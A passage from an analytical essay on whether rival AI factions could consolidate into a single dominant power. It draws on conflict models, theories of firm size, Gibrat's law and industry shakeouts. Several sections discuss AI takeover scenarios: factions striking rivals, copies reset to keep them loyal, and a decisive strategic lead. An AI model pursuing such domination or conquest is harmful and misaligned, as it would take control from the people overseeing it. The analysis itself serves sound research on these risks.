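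| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |

These extreme results depend on very precise guesses. If all the standard deviations in the second case were three times as large, the chance of a single winner would rise from 0.3 percent to about 18 percent. If the average lag were 27 instead of 15, the chance would be 50 percent. The model helps show which quantities matter, but it can't be used to forecast without much better estimates of them.

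How much a lag matters also depends on how quickly a rival can attack. A company can easily survive being four months behind a competitor, which is the recent gap between open-weight and closed AI models, but the same lag would be fatal to a faction whose rival could prepare an attack in a week.

Drawing on cybersecurity research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that defending may take longer than attacking, which would be enough to produce a single winner even without any lag. If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a one in ten chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker found. But if the defender finds nine, its chance rises to nine in ten. The advantage may therefore shift to defense when both sides invest heavily, as powerful AI factions presumably would.

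The leader may also decide not to attack. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, peace is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one third. If retaliation or the loss of trade reduced the value of a failed attack to zero, it would need a chance above 60 percent. If a failed attack left it as well off as peace, any chance of success would be enough.

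Uncertainty about who is ahead also makes attack less attractive. A system that might be behind has to worry that its rival will strike first, so it has more reason to work on its defenses. Additional rivals also discourage attack, because the attacker has to defeat all of them to be the only one left. If it has a 90 percent chance of beating each rival and the results are independent, its chance of beating five is 59 percent, and its chance of beating ten is 35 percent. But the results may not be independent, because one flaw could disable all the rivals if they run similar software.

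Some of the model's assumptions may overstate the chance of a single winner. For instance, it assumes that a successful attack permanently disables the victim. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a military AGI would not protect a country from an enemy's nuclear weapons as long as such weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. A faction with hidden missiles, or hidden copies of itself, might retaliate after an attack that seemed to succeed.

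In the model, a completed defense also works against every later attack. Wiseman's argument suggests that this is too optimistic. If strength keeps shifting, a faction that was safe last year may be vulnerable now, and its rivals have a reason to strike before it recovers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that they consider only a single encounter and leave out bargaining. They doubt that bargaining would help, because the leader could accept concessions from the second system and attack it anyway.

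Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model also assumes that only timing matters. An attack on an undefended rival always succeeds, however close the two are in ability. Bostrom, by contrast, is concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to achieve complete domination. He imagines a project that takes nine months to reach the point where progress speeds up, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, it finishes three months before its nearest rival reaches the faster stage. This acceleration makes no difference in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. They suggest that a contest success function could account for it, because the odds would then depend on each side's capability at the time of the attack.

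### The merger paradox with force

In the merger paradox, two of three equal firms lose money by merging, and the firm left outside gains. Force can change this result. Suppose three equal factions each put one unit of effort into fighting, so each has a third of the power. Two then unite and fight with two units of effort against the outsider's one.

| Decisiveness | Pair's share before | Pair's share after | Outsider's share after |
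|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 20% |

When *m* is 0.5, the pair lose by uniting and the outsider gains, as in the original paradox. When *m* is 2, the pair gain at the outsider's expense, so an outsider that sees two rivals negotiating would have a strong reason to join them, disrupt the talks or attack before they finish.

This also weakens holdouts. In Kamien and Zang's model, owners resist buyers because one who stays out can profit when the others sell. But at *m* = 2, a faction that stays out while the other two unite sees its share fall from 33 to 20 percent. Each faction's best hope is to join the first pair, so all three have a reason to agree quickly.

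The table assumes nobody changes their effort, but a united pair might decide to fight less. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and *m* is 1. Each of three factions then does best by spending about 22, for an expected net gain of 11. If two of them unite, they cut their joint spending from 44 to 25, and the outsider spends 25 as well. The pair's expected gain rises from 22 to 25, while the outsider's rises from 11 to 25. Uniting now benefits the pair, but it benefits the outsider more. The full reversal therefore requires the pair to keep using their combined strength, which seems more likely when they are fighting for survival than for a limited prize.

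Higher decisiveness makes a leader more dangerous, but it also gives weaker factions more reason to unite against it. Suppose three factions have fighting efforts of 50, 25 and 25. At *m* = 2, the leader gets 67 percent and the other two get 17 percent each. If the two weaker factions unite, they get 50 percent together. The HHI, measured by fighting effort, rises from 3,750 to 5,000, although the leader is now less able to dominate. At *m* = 0.5, the two weaker factions get 59 percent between them while separate, and uniting would reduce their share to 50 percent.

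Such an alliance may still fail to form. Krainin, in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, notes that a stronger ally makes an alliance more threatening but also demands a larger share of the gains. The leader could also offer one weaker faction a better deal than the other weaker faction can. If the alliance does form and wins, its members may next have to fight each other. If they merge completely to avoid that, the world has one faction fewer, and the merged faction may become a singleton like the one they allied to stop.

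### Which market results still hold

The table below applies these models to the main market results from the earlier sections. "Survives" means the result should still hold among armed factions, "weakens" means it holds less often or less strongly, and "reverses" means the opposite may happen under the stated conditions.

| Result in markets | Among factions that can fight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
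| High fixed costs leave room for only a few rivals | Survives | Separate factions still duplicate these costs, and they have to pay for arms as well |
| The cheapest producer drives out the others | Weakens | Less productive rivals can arm more heavily and seize its output |
| A small lead can grow until one rival has nearly everything | Survives if *m* is above 1 | Captured resources pay for the next fight, even without customers |
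| Differences between rivals help several to survive | Weakens | Buyers can no longer protect a small rival, but war gains less if the rivals are worth more together |
| Sunk costs keep weak rivals in business | Weakens | A stronger faction can capture the plant instead of waiting for it to close |
| Patient rivals can avoid ruinous competition | Reverses if strengths keep shifting and war destroys little | Each attacks while it is strong, because later promises are not reliable |
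| New entrants wear down a monopoly | Weakens, or reverses if one faction controls what entrants need | The leader can destroy newcomers before they grow |
| A partial merger hurts its members and helps outsiders | Reverses if *m* is above 1 and the members keep up their effort | Combined forces win more than their separate shares |
| Owners who hold out can block a complete merger | Weakens | A faction left outside may face a stronger enemy |

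## Whether AI systems escape the costs that limit the size of firms

High fixed costs favour a few large factions, whether or not the factions can fight. These costs favour a single faction only if it can keep growing without becoming much harder to run. Human firms become harder to run as they grow, but Wei Dai expects AI to remove most of this difficulty because copies of one system would share the same aims. Whether that would allow a single faction to keep growing depends on what limits the size of firms.

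### One more transaction

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using markets is costly. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each deal, and a long-term contract can't specify everything they will later want. An employer avoids much of this by paying people to follow directions, within limits.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. Organizing each additional transaction may cost more as the firm grows, and the person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use resources. A large firm may also have to pay more for some inputs, such as managers who would rather run their own small businesses. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying it in the market or leaving it to another firm.

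Suppose a firm's *n*th transaction costs 1 + 0.01*n* to organize internally, while using the market costs 3 per transaction. The firm stops at 200 transactions, where the two costs are equal. An economy with 1,000 transactions to organize has room for about five such firms.

Coase expected a firm's internal costs to rise faster when its activities are far apart, differ greatly, or face frequent price changes. These conditions would make a firm harder to run even if its staff were perfectly loyal. Of his reasons for the limit on firm size, only managers' wish for independence clearly involves conflicting aims.

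### What gets lost between layers

The economist Oliver Williamson gave a more exact account in 1967, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a larger firm needs more layers of management. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is 90 percent at each step and there are five layers below the top, employees in the lowest layer carry out 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of what those at the top intended.

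Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or an argument along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. In another test, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

Losses like these can limit a firm's size. If each manager has ten subordinates, an extra layer gives the firm ten times as many workers but only nine times as much useful work. Suppose a worker who carried out the top manager's intentions perfectly would produce output worth 1.5, and each worker costs 1, including a share of the managers' pay. With three layers below the top manager, the firm has 1,000 workers who each produce 1.09, so it makes a profit. With a fourth layer, it has 10,000 workers who each produce 0.98, so it loses money.

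Information also must travel up through the same layers. A chief executive can take in only so much of it, so as the firm expands, he knows less about each part.

### What shared aims would remove

Williamson wrote that control loss would exist even if subordinates' aims matched their superiors' perfectly, although conflicting aims would make it worse. His model takes the loss as given. In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, Mookherjee (2009) reviews later attempts to derive it from conflicts of interest.

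Calvo and Wellisz model a firm in which workers dislike effort and supervisors sometimes catch them shirking. An owner who supervises everyone alone can run only a small firm, because each additional worker makes any one worker less likely to be caught. The owner can hire supervisors, but they dislike effort too, so they also need supervision. Copies of an AI system with shared aims would not need supervision to prevent shirking, but they could still misunderstand their instructions or lack information.

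Dai's argument therefore depends on how much of the loss at each layer comes from conflicting aims, and nobody has measured that for AI systems. The table shows what would happen to the example firm, which loses 10 percent at each layer, if its workers came to have the same aims.

| Part of the loss due to conflicting aims | Carried out at each layer once aims match | Carried out after five layers | Most profitable workforce |
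|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% | 1,000 |
| One fifth | 92% | 66% | 10,000 |
| Half | 95% | 77% | 10 million |
| Four fifths | 98% | 90% | More than any economy could employ |
| All | 100% | 100% | No limit |

Mookherjee notes that in Williamson's model, the best size for a firm tends to infinity as control loss approaches zero. In this example, any practical limit disappears well before the loss reaches zero. But the result depends heavily on the model. In the earlier example, where coordination costs rose with the square of output, halving them would raise the output at which one firm is cheapest only from 100 to 141. Williamson's firm gains much more because it needs only one extra layer to grow tenfold.

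AI could also reduce the losses that come from error. A digital instruction can reach every copy in its original wording. AI managers might also supervise more subordinates. Directing a million workers takes six layers if each manager has ten subordinates, but three if each has a hundred. If each layer carries out 90 percent of the intentions of the layer above, the workers carry out 53 percent of the top manager's intentions in the first case and 73 percent in the second. However, Williamson also considered that a manager who divides attention among more subordinates may lose more control over each.

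### A workforce of copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a group of digital minds could keep the same aims as it grew. The minds are emulations, which are software models of particular human brains, and they are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group could test one saved copy thoroughly, then run as many copies as it needed. After a short time, it would delete each copy and start a fresh one, before experience could change the copy's values. A government could use this method to staff its army, police and bureaucracy with emulations that stayed loyal.

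These groups would also be more productive, because they could save an emulation when it was rested and alert and start every short job from that state. Shulman expects competition to spread the practice, because productive groups could bid up the price of computing power until emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. The groups might also accept very heavy losses in war. An attacker that lost 90 percent of its members to retaliation could use the spoils to build new hardware and replace them, and its members might regard the loss as no worse than routine deletion.

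Resetting copies has a drawback that Shulman's proposal only partly avoids. Deleting a copy loses what it has learned unless it leaves notes for its successor, and the successor may misread them, much as people in Bartlett's chains misunderstood each other. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned something useful. But that state may also contain changed values, so the faction would have to test it again. A faction would have to choose how much knowledge to give up to keep its copies' aims uniform.

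Nobody has emulated a human brain, and copies of a language model may be less united than Shulman's groups. The copies start with identical software but can receive different instructions and learn different things. In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that a large group of individually capable AIs would probably pursue goals less consistently than a single, equally intelligent system, because its members may have different goals. He also notes that competition among members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

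The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a more complete solution in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Copies of one AI chief executive replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. They exchange information in the form their networks use internally, without translating it into words, and a central system absorbs what each copy has learned. There would be "approximately no miscommunication", which would remove Williamson's limit as well as agency costs. Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

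Even so, Patel doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable. A firm's internal plans can drift from reality, and profits and losses correct them from outside. The economist Kenneth Boulding similarly thought the leaders of large authoritarian organizations were likely to operate in "purely imaginary worlds". A faction without customers would have no profits or losses to learn from. It could let its departments compete for resources, but it would still have to decide what counted as success.

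Rivals would provide one outside test of a faction's plans, because a faction with badly mistaken plans might lose a war. That test would end when the last rival was gone. Such planning errors might therefore not prevent a faction from becoming a singleton, but might make it run the world badly afterward.

### How much a headquarters should own

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) offers the most explicit model of how AI could enlarge firms. The chapter, written for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, begins with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because no single mind can gather everything that people know about their local circumstances.

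The model has a headquarters and two managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, like learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat. They divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. A manager who owns her café has more to fall back on if negotiations fail, so she has more reason to make the effort.

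Let *λ* be the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates both cafés. Let *α* be a manager's productivity when working alone, as a fraction of her productivity with headquarters and one café. Apart from terms that are the same in both cases, her incentive is proportional to *λ*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + *α*/2 if she owns her own. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. Headquarters also has at least as much incentive under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If *α* is 0.2, coordination has to raise productivity by more than 60 percent to meet the condition.

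If a manager can't pass on what she knows, however, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café without her, and it is more efficient for her to own it, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will weaken his argument by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can use. AI can also help headquarters process more of that data. With 21 cafés and *α* still at 0.2, if headquarters can handle information from only seven cafés, *λ* must be above 3.66 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can handle information from all 21, a *λ* above 1.22 is enough.

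Processing capacity would still be limited. By Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's figures, AI models in 2025 could process at most a couple of thousand pages at once. If a million copies each wrote ten pages a day, a central system with that capacity could take in only one page in 5,000 of a day's output at a time. It would have to process the rest in separate batches or rely on summaries, which can leave out something important.

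Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They point to American retailing, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and which cookies to bake. These examples fit the prediction, but most of the rise in retail concentration came before capable AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue.

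The model also assumes that the two managers can't make a deal without headquarters. That assumption suits a café chain, but it excludes independent factions that coordinate directly. And because the model has only one headquarters, it can be used to work out how much that headquarters should own, but not how many rival headquarters will survive.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognize that some decisions would stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI. Messages take time to travel, which matters in combat and high-speed trading, and a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines also couldn't cover every event. But local decisions don't require separate factions, since a drone that fires without waiting for orders still belongs to its faction if it shares the faction's aims.

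The chapter's discussant, the economist Avi Goldfarb, argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge could also move away from headquarters. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters often holds the expertise in marketing and supply. An owner whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also expects AI to spread as widely as earlier computers did, and says the chapter gives no specific reason why it wouldn't.

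These objections are weaker when applied to rival factions. A company sells its AI because customers pay for it, but a faction that feared its rivals would have good reason to keep its best systems to itself.

### Cheaper dealings between rivals

Goldfarb adds that better coordination could help small firms work together. Online marketplaces already give thousands of independent sellers access to logistics and payment systems that they couldn't build alone. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents acting for people will lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out in workshop slides for the same work that many of these costs are labour costs. The agents could also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare, so Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat the overall effect on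 welfare as an empirical question.

If AI reduces the cost of both organizing work within firms and using markets, firms could become larger or smaller. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which he said would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work internally. The table applies his rule to the earlier example.

| Case | Cost of the *n*th internal transaction | Cost of dealing with outsiders | Firm stops growing at |
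|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 + 0.01*n* | 3 | 200 |
| AI halves internal costs only | 0.5 + 0.005*n* | 3 | 500 |
| AI halves both | 0.5 + 0.005*n* | 1.5 | 200 |
| AI halves internal costs and cuts outside costs by two thirds | 0.5 + 0.005*n* | 1 | 100 |
| AI halves internal costs, but no court enforces contracts | 0.5 + 0.005*n* | 5 | 900 |

The last case may be the closest to AI factions. Agents could draft contracts between rivals at very low cost, but the contracts would be of little use if nobody enforced them. One faction would then organize nine tenths of the 1,000 transactions. The absence of government would make dealings between factions more expensive, but it wouldn't affect dealings within a faction whose members share the same aims, because those don't need courts.

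AI might also substitute for courts. Shulman suggests that two suspicious powers could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program that both sides could examine, and their messages would be short and public. The powers would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take home military secrets. If this worked, rivals could deal with each other easily and stay independent. But Shulman thinks a larger version could unite many groups into a singleton, because it could inspect every member and punish any that broke the rules.

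### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can already test how well AI agents coordinate on a shared task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with teams across 260 configurations, using language models from three families and six sets of test tasks. In the four team designs, members work independently, coordinate through a central agent, coordinate directly with each other, or use both kinds of coordination. The researchers standardized the tools, prompts and computing power so that differences in performance would reflect how the agents were organized.

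Coordination helped less once a single agent was good enough at a task. Teams of agents also appeared to have extra overhead on tasks that required many tools. Errors tended to spread more in teams without central checking than in those with it.

Checking can matter a great deal when a job has many steps. Suppose ten agents each do one step, each step has a 98 percent chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result. The job succeeds 82 percent of the time. If a checker catches and corrects four fifths of the mistakes, it succeeds 96 percent of the time. But if the checker is a copy of the agents and has the same blind spots, it might catch only a fifth of their mistakes, and the job would succeed 85 percent of the time. Identical copies may therefore agree easily but be poor at correcting each other.

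Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two other studies from 2025 as a sign that AI may favour centralization, since one strong agent can do work that would otherwise need a team. Cemri and colleagues found that teams of language-model agents often fail to beat a good single agent and can be less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single search agent did better than several teams.

The same results also count against the idea that shared aims let agents coordinate without overhead. The members of these teams all worked on the same task, so conflicting aims probably explain little of their losses. One strong agent can avoid the overhead on a single task, but a faction that ran mines, power stations and chip factories would need many agents working at once. Better models might reduce both the overhead and the need for teams.

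Tests with copies of one model could show how a faction's overhead changes as it adds members. They reveal much less about relations between factions, whose agents might lie to each other, sabotage each other's work or break agreements. Overhead alone also doesn't show that several factions will last, because smaller factions have it too. The outcome depends on how the largest faction's extra overhead compares with what it gains from its size.

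That difference might have to be very large. In Epoch AI's formula with *c* equal to 1, two equal factions together produce only half as much as one faction with all the chips. For the two to produce more, coordination losses would have to make the combined faction less than half as efficient as the separate ones. At a loss of 10 percent per layer of management, it would need seven more layers than either of them. With ten subordinates per manager, doubling the workforce adds at most one. If returns to computing power are that strong, losses like those in Williamson's example would not stop the factions from merging. If those returns run out, even a small overhead could make separate factions more productive.

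## Whether a lead widens or fades: what the sizes of firms show

Even if an AI faction lost little by growing, it would need time to pull away from its rivals, and they might catch up first. There is a long record of firms' leads growing or disappearing. But a few firms can become far larger than the rest even if none has any advantage, so a firm's large size does not prove that being large helped it grow.

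### Unequal sizes without any advantage

Gibrat's law, which Robert Gibrat described in 1931, treats a firm's growth rate as random and independent of its size. Under this law, a firm with ten employees is as likely to grow by a fifth in a year as a firm with ten thousand. Growth compounds from year to year, so firms that start out equal become increasingly unequal in size.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Suppose a firm's growth in one year, measured in logarithms, has a standard deviation of 0.2 and doesn't depend on the year before. After *t* years, the logarithms of the firms' sizes have a standard deviation of 0.2 × √*t*. After 25 years the standard deviation is 1, so a firm one standard deviation above the middle is 2.7 (*e*¹) times the typical size. After 100 years the standard deviation is 2, and such a firm is 7.4 (*e*²) times the typical size.

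The last column of the table applies this to two rivals that start out equal. Half the time, the larger one has more than the share shown.

| Years | Standard deviation in logarithms | Size of a firm one standard deviation above the middle | Median share of the larger of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 times typical | 55% |
| 25 | 1 | 2.7 times typical | 72% |
| 100 | 2 | 7.4 times typical | 87% |
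| 400 | 4 | 55 times typical | 98% |

The larger rival is no better than the smaller one, and the ratio of their sizes is as likely to fall next year as to rise. Its lead still becomes safer with time. A rival with a 28 percent share after 25 years has a one in four chance of being ahead 25 years later, while a rival with a 13 percent share after 100 years has only a 9 percent chance. If one AI faction held 87 percent of all resources, this would not show that it was more capable. Those resources would be just as dangerous to the other faction if they had been won by luck.

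### Why the sizes of firms settle into a pattern

On its own, Gibrat's process would make sizes more and more unequal, but entry and exit can stop this. Suppose firms come in sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each year, a third of the firms of every size double and two thirds halve, which leaves the average unchanged, because ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × ½ = 1. When a firm of size 1 would halve, it closes instead, and a new firm of size 1 replaces it.

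The number of firms of each size stops changing when as many firms move up from that size as move down to it. A third of the firms of size 1 must then equal two thirds of the firms of size 2, so there are half as many firms of size 2 as of size 1, and half as many of size 4 as of size 2. Individual firms keep rising and falling, but the pattern stays the same. This pattern is a Zipf distribution, in which the chance that a firm is larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size.

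The sizes of American firms come close to a Zipf distribution. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used census data on about 4.8 million firms that had employees in 1997. On a graph with logarithmic scales, their sizes fell near a line with a slope of −1.008, compared with −1 for an exact Zipf distribution. He found much the same when he measured size by revenue and when he used data from 1992.

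The table adds up Axtell's counts. The predictions start from the number of firms with at least 122 employees and assume an exact Zipf distribution.

| Employees | Firms of at least this size | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 75,824 | starting point |
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 8,456 |
| 9,842 | 842 | 940 |
| 88,574 | 54 | 104 |
| 265,721 | 6 | 35 |
| 797,162 | 0 | 12 |

The prediction fits well over most of the range of firm sizes, but there are fewer very large firms than it predicts. The coordination costs that Coase and Williamson described might explain the shortfall, although a slightly steeper slope would also account for part of it.

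The largest firm's share depends on how many firms there are. In the simplest version of the pattern, the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on.

| Number of rivals | Share of the largest | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 3,280 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 34% | 1,806 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 19% | 608 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 293 | 34 |
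| 5 million | 6% | 64 | 156 |

With 5 million firms, the top 1 percent would hold about 71 percent of the total. Four AI factions with shares of 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent would also fit the pattern, so a leader with almost half of all power would not by itself be a sign that the world is heading for a singleton. But the pattern depends on newcomers replacing the firms that close. If the existing factions kept newcomers out, for instance by controlling the chip supply, nothing in Gibrat's process would stop inequality from growing.

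A good fit also doesn't prove that luck alone made firms the size they are. Axtell objects that random-growth models are not written in terms of economic variables. Axtell also found, in *Firm Sizes* (2006), that the sizes of real firms fluctuate quite differently from those in a standard random-growth model.

### Growth and seizure

In Gibrat's process, one firm's growth takes nothing directly from another. A bad year shrinks a firm by a percentage of its size, so it can become tiny but never reaches zero. Given unlimited time, the smaller of two such rivals is certain to retake the lead, though the wait may be extremely long.

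Fighting over resources can instead leave one side with everything. Suppose one faction has 60 units and another has 40, and in each round each side has an even chance of taking 10 units from the other. They continue until one side has nothing left. This takes 24 rounds on average, which is the product of their starting holdings measured in 10-unit stakes (6 × 4). The weaker side wins 40 percent of the time, because in a fair game each side's chance of taking everything equals its starting share.

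| Chance that the stronger side wins a round | Stake | Average number of rounds | Chance that the weaker side ends with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 96 | 40% |
| 50% | 10 | 24 | 40% |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 40% |
| Equal to its share of resources | 10 | 8 | 25% |

In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, a lead fades when decisiveness is low enough, because the two sides divide the resources after each round. Here, the winner takes the whole stake, and one side eventually ends up with everything even though extra resources don't help it fight. Smaller stakes only delay this outcome, and halving the stake makes the contest last four times as long. Two factions that only raided each other's outposts might therefore coexist for a very long time.

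The comparison with firms therefore depends on whether factions mostly build new resources or take existing ones. A lead that comes from luck can still be reversed if they mostly build. If they mostly take, a loser is eliminated permanently, and several rivals can last only if they stop fighting or new ones keep appearing.

### How cars and tires came down to a few producers

Some leads widen because size helps. Economists call a sharp fall in the number of producers in an industry a shakeout, and it can happen even while sales are growing. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, traced every American car manufacturer from 1895 to 1966. The number of firms peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941. Ford and General Motors made 38 percent of the industry's output in 1911 and over 60 percent by the 1920s. After 1930, those two and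 Chrysler made more than 80 percent.

The tire industry followed a similar path. Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* counts 157 American producers in 1917, 278 in 1922, 122 in 1929 and 49 in 1950. The four largest companies held 79 percent of the market in 1931. Firms that entered before 1917 survived 13 years on average, while those that entered between 1917 and 1922 survived seven.

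Klepper explains shakeouts by larger firms' higher returns to research. An improvement that lowers the cost of each unit is worth more to a firm that makes more units. Suppose spending *r* on research cuts the cost per unit by 0.1 × √*r*. A firm that makes 100 units does best by spending 25, which cuts its unit cost by 0.5. A firm that makes 200 units does best by spending 100, which cuts its unit cost by 1.

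In Klepper's model, other firms can copy each improvement after one period, but by then the large firm has made another. Expanding quickly is expensive, so firms grow gradually, and those that entered early have an advantage because they have had longer to grow. As firms expand, the price falls until no newcomer can make a profit. Entry stops, and the smallest and least inventive firms begin to leave.

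Economists disagree about what caused the wave of exits from the tire industry. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes it to the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916 for mixing rubber with chemicals. In that account, firms that failed to adopt new technology had to leave.

Buenstorf and Klepper instead emphasize the cord tire, a more durable design that took over almost the whole market between 1917 and 1925. At first, only ten firms made it and nobody knew how well it would sell. This uncertainty drew in newcomers, because some expected more from the design than the established firms did. But the largest producers had the most customers to convert and the most reason to improve the design, so the new technology eventually strengthened them. More than half of the firms that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted less than five years.

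*Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (Klepper, 2002) finds the same rise and fall in the number of television and penicillin producers. A shakeout can also come late. The number of American laser producers rose for 35 years, then fell by half in ten years.

A leader need not become a monopolist, and the car and tire industries both kept several producers. In Klepper's model, the leader's advantage is limited because research has diminishing returns and improvements spread to other firms. An AI faction might prevent that spread by keeping its discoveries secret. It might also grow faster than a car company, because it could copy its workers instead of hiring and training them. A larger faction would gain more from research even without customers, since a faction that ran more power stations would save more from a better design.

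In the car industry, employees left existing firms to start rival ones, which might not happen among AI factions. Klepper attributes Detroit's dominance to four successful early firms and the successful firms that their former employees started. Copies of an AI system would have no reason to leave if they shared its aims.

### A century of larger firms

Concentration has risen across the American economy as well as in particular industries. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) measured the rise in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, using tax records that go back to 1918. The largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018.

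The table gives the average share of assets held by the largest 1 percent in each decade.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Manufacturing became more concentrated mainly before the 1970s, and services mainly afterwards. Kwon and colleagues conclude that recent events alone can't fully explain the rise in concentration. International trade, for instance, grew little in the first half of the twentieth century, when manufacturing was already becoming more concentrated.

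Concentration kept rising for a century, so firm sizes had not already settled into a stable pattern, and something probably favoured large firms. But the top 1 percent is a large group, containing about 58,000 of the roughly 5.8 million corporations in the United States in 2010. Even the top 0.1 percent, whose share of assets rose from 47 to 88 percent, contained thousands. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of a few giant firms, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends, and that individual markets may become less concentrated as large firms expand into more places and products.

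The concentration of employment has changed much less. The largest 1 percent of firms by employment had 55 percent of all workers in 1979 and about 60 percent in the 2010s. Large firms seem to have found ways to produce more without hiring many more people. In Williamson's account, managing people limits the size of a firm, so this gives some support to Dai's expectation that AI would let organizations grow. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether concentration will keep rising. They note that some earlier thinkers expected large enterprises to become all-powerful, while others thought large organizations face limits.

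### How long leaders stay in front

The share held by the largest firms can rise even if the firms at the top change. Liu (2021), in *Firm Dynamics and Innovation*, separates the growth of existing leaders from their replacement by new ones. Firms grow through their own innovation and shrink when competitors innovate, and Liu finds that the first effect is the main force behind rising top shares.

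Leading US firms have also become harder to displace. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured how often one of an industry's four largest firms had dropped out of that group four years later. According to Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to*, this rate rose in the 1990s and has fallen since 2000. The researchers link the fall to custom software, in which the top firms began investing much more around 2000. If software that only the leader has can protect its position, exclusive access to better AI systems might do the same.

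Economists need to know how long a lead would last by chance before they can judge whether it has lasted unusually long. *How Long Is Long, and How Short Is Short?* (Lien, 2006) describes a test by John Sutton that compares real periods of leadership with those in a random walk, where market shares move up and down by chance. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of a market and its nearest competitor has 30, and the gap between them changes at random with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year. Half of such leaders would lose first place within about nine years. If most real leaders in this position lasted for thirty years, chance would be a poor explanation.

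The same test could be useful for studying AI developers. The top model has changed often, but the leading scores are so close that this would be likely even if one company had a small lasting advantage.

### Leads in time and leads in ideas

Some writers think a lead that looks modest today could be decisive once AI speeds up progress. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from a forecast by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this gradual picture to mean that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate.

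Kokotajlo replies with examples from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He estimates that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910, so a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 percent or more.

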